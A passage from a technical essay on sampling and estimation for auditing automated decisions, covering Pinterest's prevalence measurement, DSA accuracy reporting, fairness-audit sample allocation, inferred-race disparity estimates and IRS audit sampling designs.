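$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{i\in S} C_i Y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i\in S} C_i/p_i}.$$

When both exponents are 1 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the views cancel and each post's weight is one divided by its score. Suppose a sample contains two violating posts that each score 0.8 and two acceptable posts that score 0.4 and 0.1. The estimate is $(1.25+1.25)/(1.25+1.25+2.5+10)$, or about 17%, although half the sampled posts break the rule.

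The same sample provides estimates for segments such as countries, parts of the site and ages of content. For each sampled post, Pinterest saves the number of views in each segment. If 300 of a post's 1,000 views came from search, the post counts as 300 views in the estimate for search. The precision depends on how much the posts seen in different segments overlap. If people in a country account for 1% of all views but see the same posts as everyone else, the country's estimate can be nearly as precise as the overall one. If they see entirely different posts, only about 1% of the sample is relevant, and the standard error is about ten times as large relative to the rate.

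When Pinterest updates the model that produces the scores, it estimates prevalence with both the old and new versions and checks that the results agree within their statistical uncertainty. This should catch large mistakes in the recorded probabilities. It is less useful if both versions give very low scores to the same violating posts, because both samples usually miss those posts and both estimates are usually too low. Dobi and colleagues include an optional comparison with sampling by views alone, which is a better test for that problem.

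### More violations without more precision

Over a year of daily runs, using the scores raised the share of violating posts in Pinterest's samples by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues say this reduces the number of labels needed for a given interval width, but the higher share of violating posts does not show this by itself.

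In the running example, reviewing decisions with probability proportional to their risk finds 11.5 times as many errors as reviewing them with equal probability. The resulting estimate is no more precise, however, because the few low-risk errors in the sample have very large weights.

Pinterest also publishes the smallest change that it can usually detect between two weekly averages, relative to the usual prevalence:

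| Policy area | Labels a day | Increase in share of violating posts | Detectable weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times | 5.0% |

"Usually" here means an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If $h$ is the margin of error for one day and the days are independent, the smallest detectable relative change is about $0.76\,h/\theta$. Detecting a 5% change therefore requires a daily margin of about 6.6% of the prevalence. In practice, days are not independent, because topics and policies change, so Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case and check it against past results.

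For area C, that margin implies at least about 800 violating posts among each day's 10,000 posts, since no choice of weights can make up for having too few. With 2,000 reviews a month and Neyman allocation, the auditor in the running example expects to find only 45 errors. The smallest change this auditor could usually detect between two months is about 0.53 percentage points, or four fifths of the error rate.

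### What the published simulation favours

Dobi and colleagues also simulate a population of 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% break the rule. Sampling by views times score gives narrower intervals than sampling by views alone. By the usual variance formula, the published settings imply that using the score quadruples the share of violating posts in the sample and cuts the variance by about 72%, which roughly halves the interval's width.

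Those settings suit the method well. Acceptable posts have an average score of 0.2 and violating posts an average of 0.8. About 57% of acceptable posts score below 0.2, but fewer than one in 5,000 violating posts do. The population contains only about 1,500 violating posts, so usually none of them score below 0.2. The sampling plan can therefore neglect more than half the population with little risk of missing a violating post.

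The simulated score also rises much more slowly than the true risk. A post with a score of 0.8 is about 73,000 times as likely to break the rule as a post with a score of 0.2, but it is only four times as likely to be selected per view. The slower rise avoids the mistake of sampling in proportion to risk, which would happen if the score were closer to the true probability.

A less reliable score would remove most of the gain. If a quarter of the violating posts had scores like those of acceptable posts, the reduction in variance would fall from 72% to about 14%, and if 31% did, there would be no reduction. In the running example, the low band contains 28% of the errors.

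The minimum weight offers almost no protection against such cases. With both exponents set to 1, the formula is a defensive mixture of sampling by views times score and sampling by views alone. If $\bar s$ is the average score across views, the share drawn by views alone is

$$\lambda=\frac{\varepsilon}{\bar s+\varepsilon}.$$

The simulation uses $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and an average score of about 0.2, so this share is about one draw in 200,000. Even a sample of 100,000 posts would usually contain no such draws. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.023 would raise the share to 10%, the lower end of Hesterberg's usual range.

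Pinterest's dashboards could also misstate a plan's precision, because they use Kish's shortcut for effective sample size. With 10,000 labels in the simulation, the shortcut gives about 3,800, while the true figure is about 36,000. An engineer who adjusted the exponents to raise the shortcut's figure could make the estimate worse.

### Labels from a language model

An AI model that reads both images and text does most of Pinterest's labelling. Specialists review its instructions, and the model must pass a test on posts the specialists have already labelled before Pinterest uses its results. People then check a random subsample of each day's posts. In internal tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and each label cost about 95% less.

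Cheap labels make daily samples of 100,000 possible, but false alarms can still distort the measured prevalence of rare violations. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.5% and an update to the labelling model makes it wrongly flag three in every 10,000 acceptable posts. The measured prevalence rises to about 0.53%, a 6% increase, as large as the changes Pinterest wants to detect. People would have to check about 10,000 acceptable posts to find three such mistakes.

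Dobi and colleagues give a formula for correcting label errors, but Pinterest prefers to leave its main figure uncorrected and monitor the error rates separately. They report that in many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in topics cause more of the short-term variation than sampling does. A larger sample would not help when labelling is the main problem.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

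Prevalence measures the violating content that remains visible. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a common template for these reports. The largest platforms first used it for the second half of 2025, with reports due by the end of February 2026. They must give three figures for each type of automated system: accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were right; precision, the share of removals that were right; and recall, the share of violating content that the system removed. They must also break these figures down by official EU language, describe how they calculated them, and give a measure of exposure, such as the share of views that went to violating content.

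The template partly answers Davy's complaint in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the Act mostly requires counts of removals and appeals, which cannot show whether moderation is accurate. Recall is the hardest of the three figures to estimate, because reviewers must search the posts the system left up for violations. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* tested this with a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments. The filter caught only a third of the toxic comments, yet its accuracy was nearly 95% because most comments were harmless. To estimate what the filter had missed, the best stratified design needed as few as half the labels that equal-chance sampling did.

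The first harmonised figures, which Trujillo and colleagues collected, are difficult to compare. If a platform's three figures describe the same set of content, they also reveal what share of that set broke the rules. Writing $A$, $P$ and $R$ for accuracy, precision and recall, and $\pi$ for that share,

$$1-A=\pi\left[(1-R)+R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets represents missed violations and the second wrongful removals. Solving for $\pi$ gives the last column, which is approximate because the published figures are rounded:

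| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |

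The implied shares suggest that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube tested their systems on mostly acceptable content, while TikTok, X and Pinterest used sets made up mainly of violations. Snapchat's figures cannot all come from one set, because a system with the precision and recall it reported would have an accuracy of at least about 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported. The figures may come from separate samples or be averages across countries.

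TikTok's recall of 93.8% may leave out violations that nobody noticed. According to Social Media Today, the company claims that automated systems acted on the same percentage of violating content without human review, and TikTok may have counted only violations that someone eventually found. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the common template. The fall to 91.8% could reflect a change of definition as easily as worse moderation.

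The breakdowns by language are also incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest provided no breakdown.

The regulation requires a description of the method but does not specifically require the sample size, the selection probabilities or a confidence interval. Meta explains on its website that it estimates precision by reviewing samples of removed content and reports a 95% range, but it gives neither the sample size nor the selection probabilities. It also says that the measure covers most of its enforcement actions, so some have no chance of being reviewed. YouTube and Pinterest have described their sampling in much more detail, but those descriptions cover prevalence rather than the error rates in the table. Readers cannot determine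 the margin of error for Facebook's recall of 52% from the published number alone.

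## Sampling more from small groups to compare error rates

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Journalists and researchers drew attention to such gaps with audits of criminal-risk scores in 2016 and of face-analysis software in 2018. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, point out that neither audit reported how uncertain its estimates were. New York City's Local Law 144 now requires bias audits of automated decision systems, as Ajarra and Basu (2026) note in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*.

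A sample drawn to estimate the overall error rate is poorly suited to comparing groups when one of them is small. Suppose that errors in a month of one million decisions are more common than in the running example. The system is wrong in 4% of cases for a group that makes up 5% of the total, and in 2% of cases for everyone else. If auditors review 2,000 decisions chosen with equal probability, only about 100 will come from the small group, and about four of those will be errors. The standard error of the estimated difference between the two rates is 2.0 percentage points, as large as the true difference.

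The remedy is to oversample the group by giving its cases a higher chance of review. The table shows several ways to divide the 2,000 reviews. The last column gives the chance that the auditor detects the gap, meaning that a 95% interval for the difference in error rates excludes zero.

| Plan | Group | Everyone else | Standard error of the difference (points) | Standard error of the overall rate (points) | Chance of detecting the gap |
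|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100 | 1,900 | 1.99 | 0.32 | 17% |
| Neyman, for the overall rate | 137 | 1,863 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 22% |
| Halfway between proportional and equal | 550 | 1,450 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 75% |
| Best for the difference | 1,167 | 833 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 76% |

With the equal split, the auditor finds about 60 errors, or 3% of the cases reviewed, so still needs design weights to recover the overall rate of 2.1%. Each reviewed case from the small group represents 50 decisions, and each of the others represents 950.

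### The best allocation for a difference

Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of the outcomes in the two groups. The variance of the estimated difference is the sum of the two groups' variances, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again gives the lowest value it can take:

$$V_{\text{diff}}=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{n_2}\;\ge\;\frac{(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)^2}{n},\qquad\text{with equality when}\quad \frac{n_1}{n}=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}.$$

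This formula doesn't include the size of each group. A small group contributes little to the overall rate, but a comparison depends equally on both groups. In the example, the small group's best share of the sample is 58%, and an equal split does almost as well.

Singh and colleagues turn the formula into a sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap $\tau$ that exceeds a tolerated gap $\tau_0$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about

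$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}{\tau-\tau_0}\right)^2$$

reviews. In the example, detecting any gap at all takes about 2,200 reviews under the best allocation and about 15,500 with equal chances. Showing that the gap exceeds one point takes four times as many.

Rarer errors make the comparison harder. If the error rates were 1.24% in the group and 0.62% elsewhere, which would match the running example's overall rate of 0.65%, even the best split would detect the gap in only 31% of months. The auditor could also stratify by risk within each group. If the risk score worked as well in both groups as it does in the running example, this would reduce the standard error by about a quarter. But a model trained on few cases from a small group may score them inaccurately, so the auditor should not count on that reduction.

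### Serving both targets

Most audits must report the overall rate as well as the gap. Costa, Satorra and Ventura suggested a simple compromise in 2004, which Keto and Pahkinen (2017) describe in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*. Each group gets

$$n_h = k\,n_h^{\text{prop}}+(1-k)\,n_h^{\text{equal}},$$

where $k$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $k$ to one half gives the middle row of the table. Compared with a proportional sample, it cuts the standard error of the difference by more than half and raises that of the overall rate by only a tenth.

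An auditor can also state how much each target matters. Minimising $V_{\text{diff}}+g\,V_{\text{all}}$, where $V_{\text{all}}$ is the variance of the overall rate, gives

$$n_h\;\propto\;\sigma_h\sqrt{1+g\,W_h^2}.$$

With $g=0$ this is the best allocation for the difference, and as $g$ grows it approaches Neyman's.

A third approach is to set the precision each estimate needs and find the smallest sample that achieves it. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* does this by numerical optimisation, with limits on the relative error of each stratum's estimate and of the overall estimate. If the auditor in the example wants a standard error of at most 1 point for the group's rate and 0.35 points for the overall rate, the smallest sample has 384 reviews in the group and 1,475 elsewhere, which fits within the budget. If every decision were equally likely to be sampled, it would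 take 7,680 reviews to get 384 from the group.

### A comparison with too few recorded cases

US health insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, a step called prior authorisation. Anterior, a company that automates these reviews, compared its system's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 real cases. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) report error rates of 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men. The 95% interval for the difference is −1.74 to 0.65 percentage points.

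The medical records stated the patient's race in only 920 cases. The error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, and the interval for the difference ran from −4.82 to 3.68 points. This was barely within the company's tolerance of 5 points either way, and after adjustment for the medical guideline and one other characteristic, the interval no longer fit within it. Selvaraj and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The tolerance is also generous, since a system with error rates of 6% and 10.5% would meet it.

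The width of the interval implies that one of the two groups had fewer than 200 cases. Splitting the 920 cases equally would have reduced the margin of error from about 4.3 to 3.3 points. Recording race more often would have reduced it more, and also lowered the risk that patients whose records mention race differ from the rest.

### When the right answer decides who counts

Comparing false-negative rates is harder than comparing overall error rates, because only eligible people count and nobody knows who they are before the review. If $e_g$ is the share of group $g$ that is eligible and $F_g$ is its false-negative rate, Singh and colleagues' formula for the variance becomes

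$$\sigma_g^2=\frac{F_g(1-F_g)}{e_g}.$$

For false positives, $1-e_g$ replaces $e_g$. Suppose both groups have a false-negative rate of 20%, but 10% of one group and 30% of the other are eligible. The best allocation gives 63% of the reviews to the group where 10% are eligible. In Singh and colleagues' example of a model that predicts income, comparing true-positive rates took about 1.6 times as many cases as comparing rates of positive predictions.

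The penalty is far larger when eligibility is rare. In the earlier example of a million applications, 1.25% of applicants were eligible and the system refused 36% of them. If the small group follows the same pattern, a random sample of 1,000 of its cases would include only about 12 eligible people. Stratifying each group's cases by decision and risk, as in that example, would give a standard error of about 13 percentage points for the gap between two groups' error rates, with 1,000 reviews per group. Combining twelve monthly audits would reduce it to just under 4 points.

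Published comparisons sometimes use equally thin data. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares true-positive rates by race for a model predicting hospital readmission, with 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. Even if these had all been independent, and the true rate were 50% in both groups, the difference between the measured rates would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. When the study's models were rerun under different numerical settings, the verdict changed in six of the 17 pass-or-fail tests whose 95% interval contained the threshold, and in none of the other 43. If an auditor reports only "pass" or "fail", readers can't tell which verdicts are this uncertain.

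Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell whether a decision was correct. For example, a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) fills in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions and analyses how the model's mistakes distort the measured disparity. If the model overestimates how many refused applicants in one group would have repaid, that group will seem to have more wrongful refusals than it does. Reviewing more refusals cannot correct this, but a lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see who repays.

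### Intersecting groups and many comparisons

A system may treat women and older people well on average but older women badly. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so splitting 2,000 reviews equally gives each combination 50. At an error rate of 2%, the standard error for one combination is 2 percentage points, and reviewers find no errors in 36% of such samples.

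Statistical models can improve estimates for small groups by using data from similar groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a Bayesian model for the smallest intersecting groups. According to the paper, ignoring sampling error can make chance variation look like bias and can also hide small but real disparities in large groups. But a sampling plan that relies on such a model can leave out the small groups it is meant to protect. Keto and Pahkinen's allocation, designed for estimates by region, can give a small region a negative number of cases, which they replace with zero. An auditor who wants to know whether a group differs from the rest should set a minimum number of reviews for it.

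Comparing many groups also produces gaps by chance. Ajarra and Basu measure a system's unfairness by the largest difference between any two groups. They compare average predictions, but the same measure applied to error rates would exaggerate the disparity when samples are small. If ten groups all have an error rate of 2% and each gets 200 reviews, the gap between the highest and lowest observed rates will average about 3 percentage points.

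Twenty independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the tests (the Bonferroni correction) keeps that chance at or below 5%, but each comparison then needs about 1.9 times as many reviews for the same chance of detecting a real gap. *FairTree* (2026) presents two versions of a method for finding subgroups in which a model performs worse. In simulations, both kept false alarms near 5%, but only one reliably found a difference when the smaller group made up 20% of the sample.

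An auditor can save reviews by choosing a few important comparisons beforehand and using next month's sample to investigate any other gap that appears. When several groups are each compared with the same group, that comparison group should get more reviews than each of the others. If four groups are compared with it and error rates are similar, the best plan gives it twice as many reviews as each of the four. Out of 2,000 reviews, that is 667 for the comparison group and 333 for each of the others.

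*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) applies the betting argument behind confidence sequences to differences between groups. Auditors can use its method to track a gap in error rates as reviews arrive.

### When nobody recorded the group

Many organisations do not record race, disability or religion. The IRS, the US tax authority, does not collect taxpayers' race, yet a 2021 presidential order required federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, Treasury economists responded by working with Stanford researchers on a study of who gets audited. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) present the results in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*.

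They first estimated the probability $b_i$ that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and census block group, an area of usually 600 to 3,000 people. Let $B_i$ be 1 if the taxpayer is Black and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the IRS audited the return. The same method would work with $y_i=1$ for a wrong decision. The researchers then estimated the gap in two ways:

$$\hat D_p=\frac{\sum_i b_i y_i}{\sum_i b_i}-\frac{\sum_i (1-b_i)y_i}{\sum_i (1-b_i)},\qquad \hat D_l=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}.$$

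The probabilistic estimate $\hat D_p$ counts someone with $b_i=0.7$ as 70% of a Black taxpayer and 30% of a non-Black one. This usually makes the groups look too similar, because it mixes some of each group's outcomes into the other's average. The linear estimate $\hat D_l$ is the slope of a regression of audits on $b_i$. It corrects for this mixing, but is biased if names or neighbourhoods are related to audits for reasons other than race.

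If the probabilities are accurate, then in large samples the two estimates approach

$$D_p=D-\frac{\mathrm{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(y,B\mid b)]}{\operatorname{Var}(B)},\qquad D_l=D+\frac{\mathrm{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(y,b\mid B)]}{\operatorname{Var}(b)},$$

where $D$ is the true gap. The first covariance is positive if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same $b$. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher $b$ face more audits. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

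In a small example, two neighbourhoods have equal populations, and a minority makes up 20% of the first and 80% of the second. In the first neighbourhood, the system is wrong for 4% of the minority and 2% of the others. In the second, the rates are 4.5% and 2.5%. The true gap across both neighbourhoods is 2.3 percentage points. An auditor who does not know anyone's group sees only the neighbourhoods' total error rates, 2.4% and 4.1%. The probabilistic estimate of the gap is 1.0 points, and the linear estimate is 2.8.

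The two methods, applied to 148 million returns for 2014, put the audit rate for Black taxpayers 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points above the rate for others. The IRS audited only about 0.5% of all returns, so these gaps mean Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited. Sampling error was negligible with so many returns, so almost the whole range comes from not knowing taxpayers' race. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, the lower estimate divided by the upper equals the share of the variance in group membership that the predictions capture, here about 60%, so better predictions would bring the estimates closer together.

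The range is reliable only if the assumption about the two covariances holds. Elzayn and colleagues tested this assumption on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both covariances were positive, and results were similar with voter records from six other states. But the researchers could not confirm that the linear estimate was an upper limit for taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for people on low and middle incomes.

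The auditor knows $b_i$ for every case, so can also use it to set known inclusion probabilities for a sample audit. Selecting only cases with very high values would miss group members with less typical names or addresses, so the rest need some chance of selection too. Reviewers could then ask the 2,000 people in the sample which group they belong to, instead of asking a million. Those who decline may differ from those who answer, and the sampling weights alone do not correct for that.

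### Active fairness auditing

An audit of a live model may be limited mainly by how many decisions the auditor can request from it. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) began a line of research on choosing queries so that as few as possible are needed to estimate a gap between groups. It covered differences in how often a model makes positive decisions and left measures that depend on the right answer, such as error rates, for later work. Ajarra and Basu extend the theory to many groups and to owners who change the model's answers to hide a disparity.

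In January 2026, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) introduced a method for language models called BAFA in *Audit Me If You Can*. It estimates the difference between groups in AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In each round, BAFA:

1. trains two small language models to reproduce the audited model's answers so far, one making the gap as large as possible and the other as small as possible;
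2. treats the two resulting gaps as the ends of an interval;
3. queries the audited model on the cases where the two small models disagree most.

The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a target.

| Task | Target error in AUC | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxic comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
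| Occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold reduction in queries in the first row is the least typical. Hartmann and colleagues deliberately gave that model a large bias, and the 95% interval for the stratified figure runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. After 250 queries, BAFA's average error was 0.020 on the comments and 0.022 on the biographies, compared with 0.064 and 0.043 for stratified sampling. If error falls with the square root of the number of queries, as it usually does, stratified sampling would need roughly ten times as many queries to match BAFA on the comments and four times as many on the biographies. The stratified samples were proportional to group size, so the test does not show how BAFA compares with oversampling the smaller group.

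BAFA's intervals are less dependable than its estimates. They contained the true gap at least 95% of the time on the comments, but only 33% to 37% of the time on the biographies, where the audited model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. When the intervals missed the true gap, they missed by about 0.01 on average, which is small compared with the target error but not compared with a true gap of 0.02 to 0.045.

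These savings are mostly irrelevant to an audit of past decisions, because BAFA assumes that the auditor already knows the right answer and the group for every case and pays only for the model's output. In the running example, the system's output is already on record and the auditor pays for the right answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion. In its tests estimating gaps in the predictions of 1,650 small classifiers, more queries and a larger auditing model helped more than access to the classifiers' internal workings.

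### Objections to selecting people by protected traits

Oversampling by race or disability means treating people differently because of that trait, which anti-discrimination law often restricts. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, also bars organisations from processing data on ethnicity, religion or health unless an exception applies. Hartmann and colleagues add that large audits can conflict with the GDPR's requirement to use no more personal data than necessary. Inferring ethnicity from a name may not avoid these problems, and some people may find it more intrusive than being asked.

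The extra scrutiny can also be a burden. With an equal split in the example, someone in the small group is 19 times as likely to have a case reviewed as someone outside it. If reviewers only reread a file, the person may never notice. But Elzayn and colleagues note that during a tax audit, the IRS typically freezes the refunds of the lowest-income taxpayers, and that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to.

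Auditors using the equal split would find about 40 errors among the group's 50,000 cases and 20 among the other 950,000, so a group member would be 38 times as likely to have an error found. This helps the group if the errors are wrongful refusals, but if they are overpayments that the organisation recovers, group members will lose money because of the audit far more often than other people.

The argument for oversampling is that an audit can otherwise miss errors against a small group. If a group makes up 0.5% of cases and has a 4% error rate, a simple random sample of 2,000 cases will include about ten from that group, and about two times in three, ten reviews will find no errors. Ignoring the trait doesn't guarantee equal scrutiny either. The IRS selected audits without using race, but still audited Black taxpayers at a much higher rate than other taxpayers. "Measuring and Mitigating Racial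 Disparities in Tax Audits" traces much of the gap among people who claimed the earned income tax credit to the decision to look for overclaimed credits instead of all underreported tax.

An auditor can reduce the burden and still compare error rates. The halfway allocation in the first table lowers the group's relative chance of review from 19 times to about 7 times, and combining several months of results allows an even lower rate. Reviewers can work from files wherever possible, and the organisation can agree not to recover overpayments found only through the measurement sample. A separate team can hold the sensitive data, as in the tax study, where Treasury staff did the matching and gave the other researchers anonymised results.

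Reviewers should not see the group label if they can do their work without it. If the true error rate is 2% in both groups, but reviewers wrongly flag 3% of the correct decisions in one group and 1% in the other, the audit will show a false gap of about 2 percentage points.

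## One sample to catch errors and to measure them, tax audits from 2019

Like Britain's DWP and the US Medicare programme, the IRS for decades used one set of reviews to catch errors and another to measure them. It began redesigning its measurement sample with tax year 2019 returns, and researchers have used its records to test whether one sample could do both, which makes tax audits the best-documented case.

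Tax audits examine returns filed by people rather than automated decisions, but the design question is the same. The IRS can score every return but audit only a small share, and it wants both to recover unpaid tax and to know how much goes unpaid. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, developed a method for tax audits and suggest that online platforms could use it to choose posts for moderators. The main difference from auditing automated decisions is that a tax audit produces an amount of money rather than a yes or no, so a few very large amounts can dominate an estimate.

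### Research audits and enforcement audits

The IRS started its current research audits with about 47,000 randomly selected returns for tax year 2001, according to *Tax Administration* (2003) from GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress. From 2006 the IRS drew about 15,000 returns a year, selected at random within strata based on income and the tax credits claimed. Auditors examine these returns almost line by line. The results help the IRS estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time.

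Enforcement audits are far more common, at over 500,000 a year in the same period. The IRS selects returns where the taxpayer seems likely to owe more, and auditors usually examine only specific issues. The IRS uses the research audits to train one of the scoring models that pick enforcement cases, but the estimate of misreported individual income does not use enforcement results.

Slides from the Tax Policy Center's *12th Annual IRS/TPC Joint Research Conference on Tax Administration* (2022) report that, for tax year 2015, enforcement audits raised the tax due by $3,315 on average, while the average for all returns, estimated from the research sample, was $1,217. Treating the enforcement audits as representative would have made misreporting look about 2.7 times as large as it was.

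The research estimate, based on 13,742 audits, had a standard error of $67, or 5.5%. About four fifths of its variance came from one stratum with less than 2% of all returns. The 879 audits in that stratum gave an average of $7,057. Its standard error was $3,278, probably because a few of the audits found very large amounts.

Auditors also miss some misreporting, which matters more than sampling error. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS's adjustment for what auditors miss raised its estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014–2016.

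### How Adaptive Bin Sampling works

Henderson and colleagues call their method Adaptive Bin Sampling. Each year it works as follows:

1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The IRS audits a set number of returns with the highest predictions.
3. A formula such as $e^{\alpha r}$ turns each remaining prediction $r$ into a selection score. A larger $\alpha$ favours high predictions more strongly.
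4. A computer groups returns with similar scores into strata.
5. For each remaining audit, the computer picks a stratum with probability proportional to its average score, then picks a return at random within it.
6. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator gives the average misreporting for all returns, and the new results help retrain the model.

If $m$ audits remain after step 2, and stratum $h$ has $N_h$ returns with an average score of $\lambda_h$, each return in it has the inclusion probability

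$$\pi_i=\frac{m}{N_h}\cdot\frac{\lambda_h}{\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

The formula is exact because every stratum must contain at least $m$ returns, so no stratum can run out. The IRS could also set a minimum probability for each stratum.

The table applies steps 3 to 5 to the running example, with the three risk bands as strata, their error rates as predictions, and no automatic selections.

| $\alpha$ | Low | Middle | High | Expected errors found | Standard error (points) |
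|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 667 | 667 | 667 | 155 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 413 | 475 | 1,112 | 237 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 209 | 277 | 1,514 | 312 | 0.29 |

Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives each stratum, rather than each decision, an equal chance of selection. At $\alpha=5$, the plan finds as many errors as the earlier defensive mixture that drew a quarter of its reviews uniformly, but its standard error is slightly higher than the mixture's 0.19 points. The exponential formula gives the low and middle bands similar scores because both error rates are close to zero, so the plan reviews too few decisions from the very large low band.

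### A test on nine years of audits

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on research audits for tax years 2006 to 2014. Auditors had already examined all of these returns, so the researchers could treat them as a complete population and compare each estimate with the true average. In each of 20 runs, they took a random 80% of each year's returns, more than 10,000, and selected 600 with each method. Results arrived a year late, so every method began with two years of random selection.

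| Selection and estimate | Extra tax found | Average bias | Spread between runs | Audits with almost no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, most tax | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions and a random share, estimate from the random share | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
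| Highest predictions and a random share, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions only, estimate from a model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Random selection | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the estimate's percentage error. The last column counts audits that found less than $200.

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection and 95% as much as picking the highest predictions. But its estimates were much less precise than those from random selection. In its most productive version, the variance was about 4.4 times as high, so 600 audits measured average misreporting only about as well as 135 random ones. In the version with less spread, 600 audits measured it about as well as 216 random ones.

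Henderson and colleagues report that their best settings kept the variance to 1.7 times that of a random sample. That figure matches the ratio of the standard deviations in their table, 24.5 to 14.7, but the ratio of the variances is 2.8. They also report a 35% improvement in variance over the estimate from the random share alone. This too matches the standard deviations, while the variance fell by 57%. The wording therefore overstates the method's precision relative to a random sample and understates its improvement over the random share alone.

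That advantage may still be partly an artefact of the comparison. The estimate from the random share ignored every return that the IRS would have audited because of its high prediction. The estimate would probably have varied less if it had counted each of those returns once and used the random audits only to estimate the rest of the population.

The table's results pose a stronger challenge to unbiased estimation. When bias and spread are combined, the model-based estimate from the highest predictions had a typical error of about 19%, compared with 31% for the most productive version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. Adding a random share to the sample lowered the model-based estimate's typical error to about 10%, less than that of random selection alone.

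The researchers could measure the bias only because they had an audit result for every return. Without those results, the IRS would not know whether a model's estimate was off by 6% or 16%, or whether a new tax law had changed the bias. Averaging estimates over several years would reduce random variation, but it would not remove a bias in the same direction every year. For 2014–2016, a 16.4% error in the estimate of underreported individual income tax would have been about $46 billion a year.

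The test was also easier for every method than the real task, because it selected 600 of 10,000 returns, or about one in 17, while the research programme selected about one in 10,000. At the programme's rate, low-scoring returns could have very large design weights unless the IRS set a firm minimum for each stratum.

### The redesigned research sample

By tax year 2017, the IRS had cut its research sample to about 4,000 returns. For 2019 it drew 4,000 by the traditional method and another 4,000 by a new one, which GAO describes in *Tax Gap*. Models first predict how likely each return is to be wrong and how much tax an audit might add. The IRS then draws two samples:

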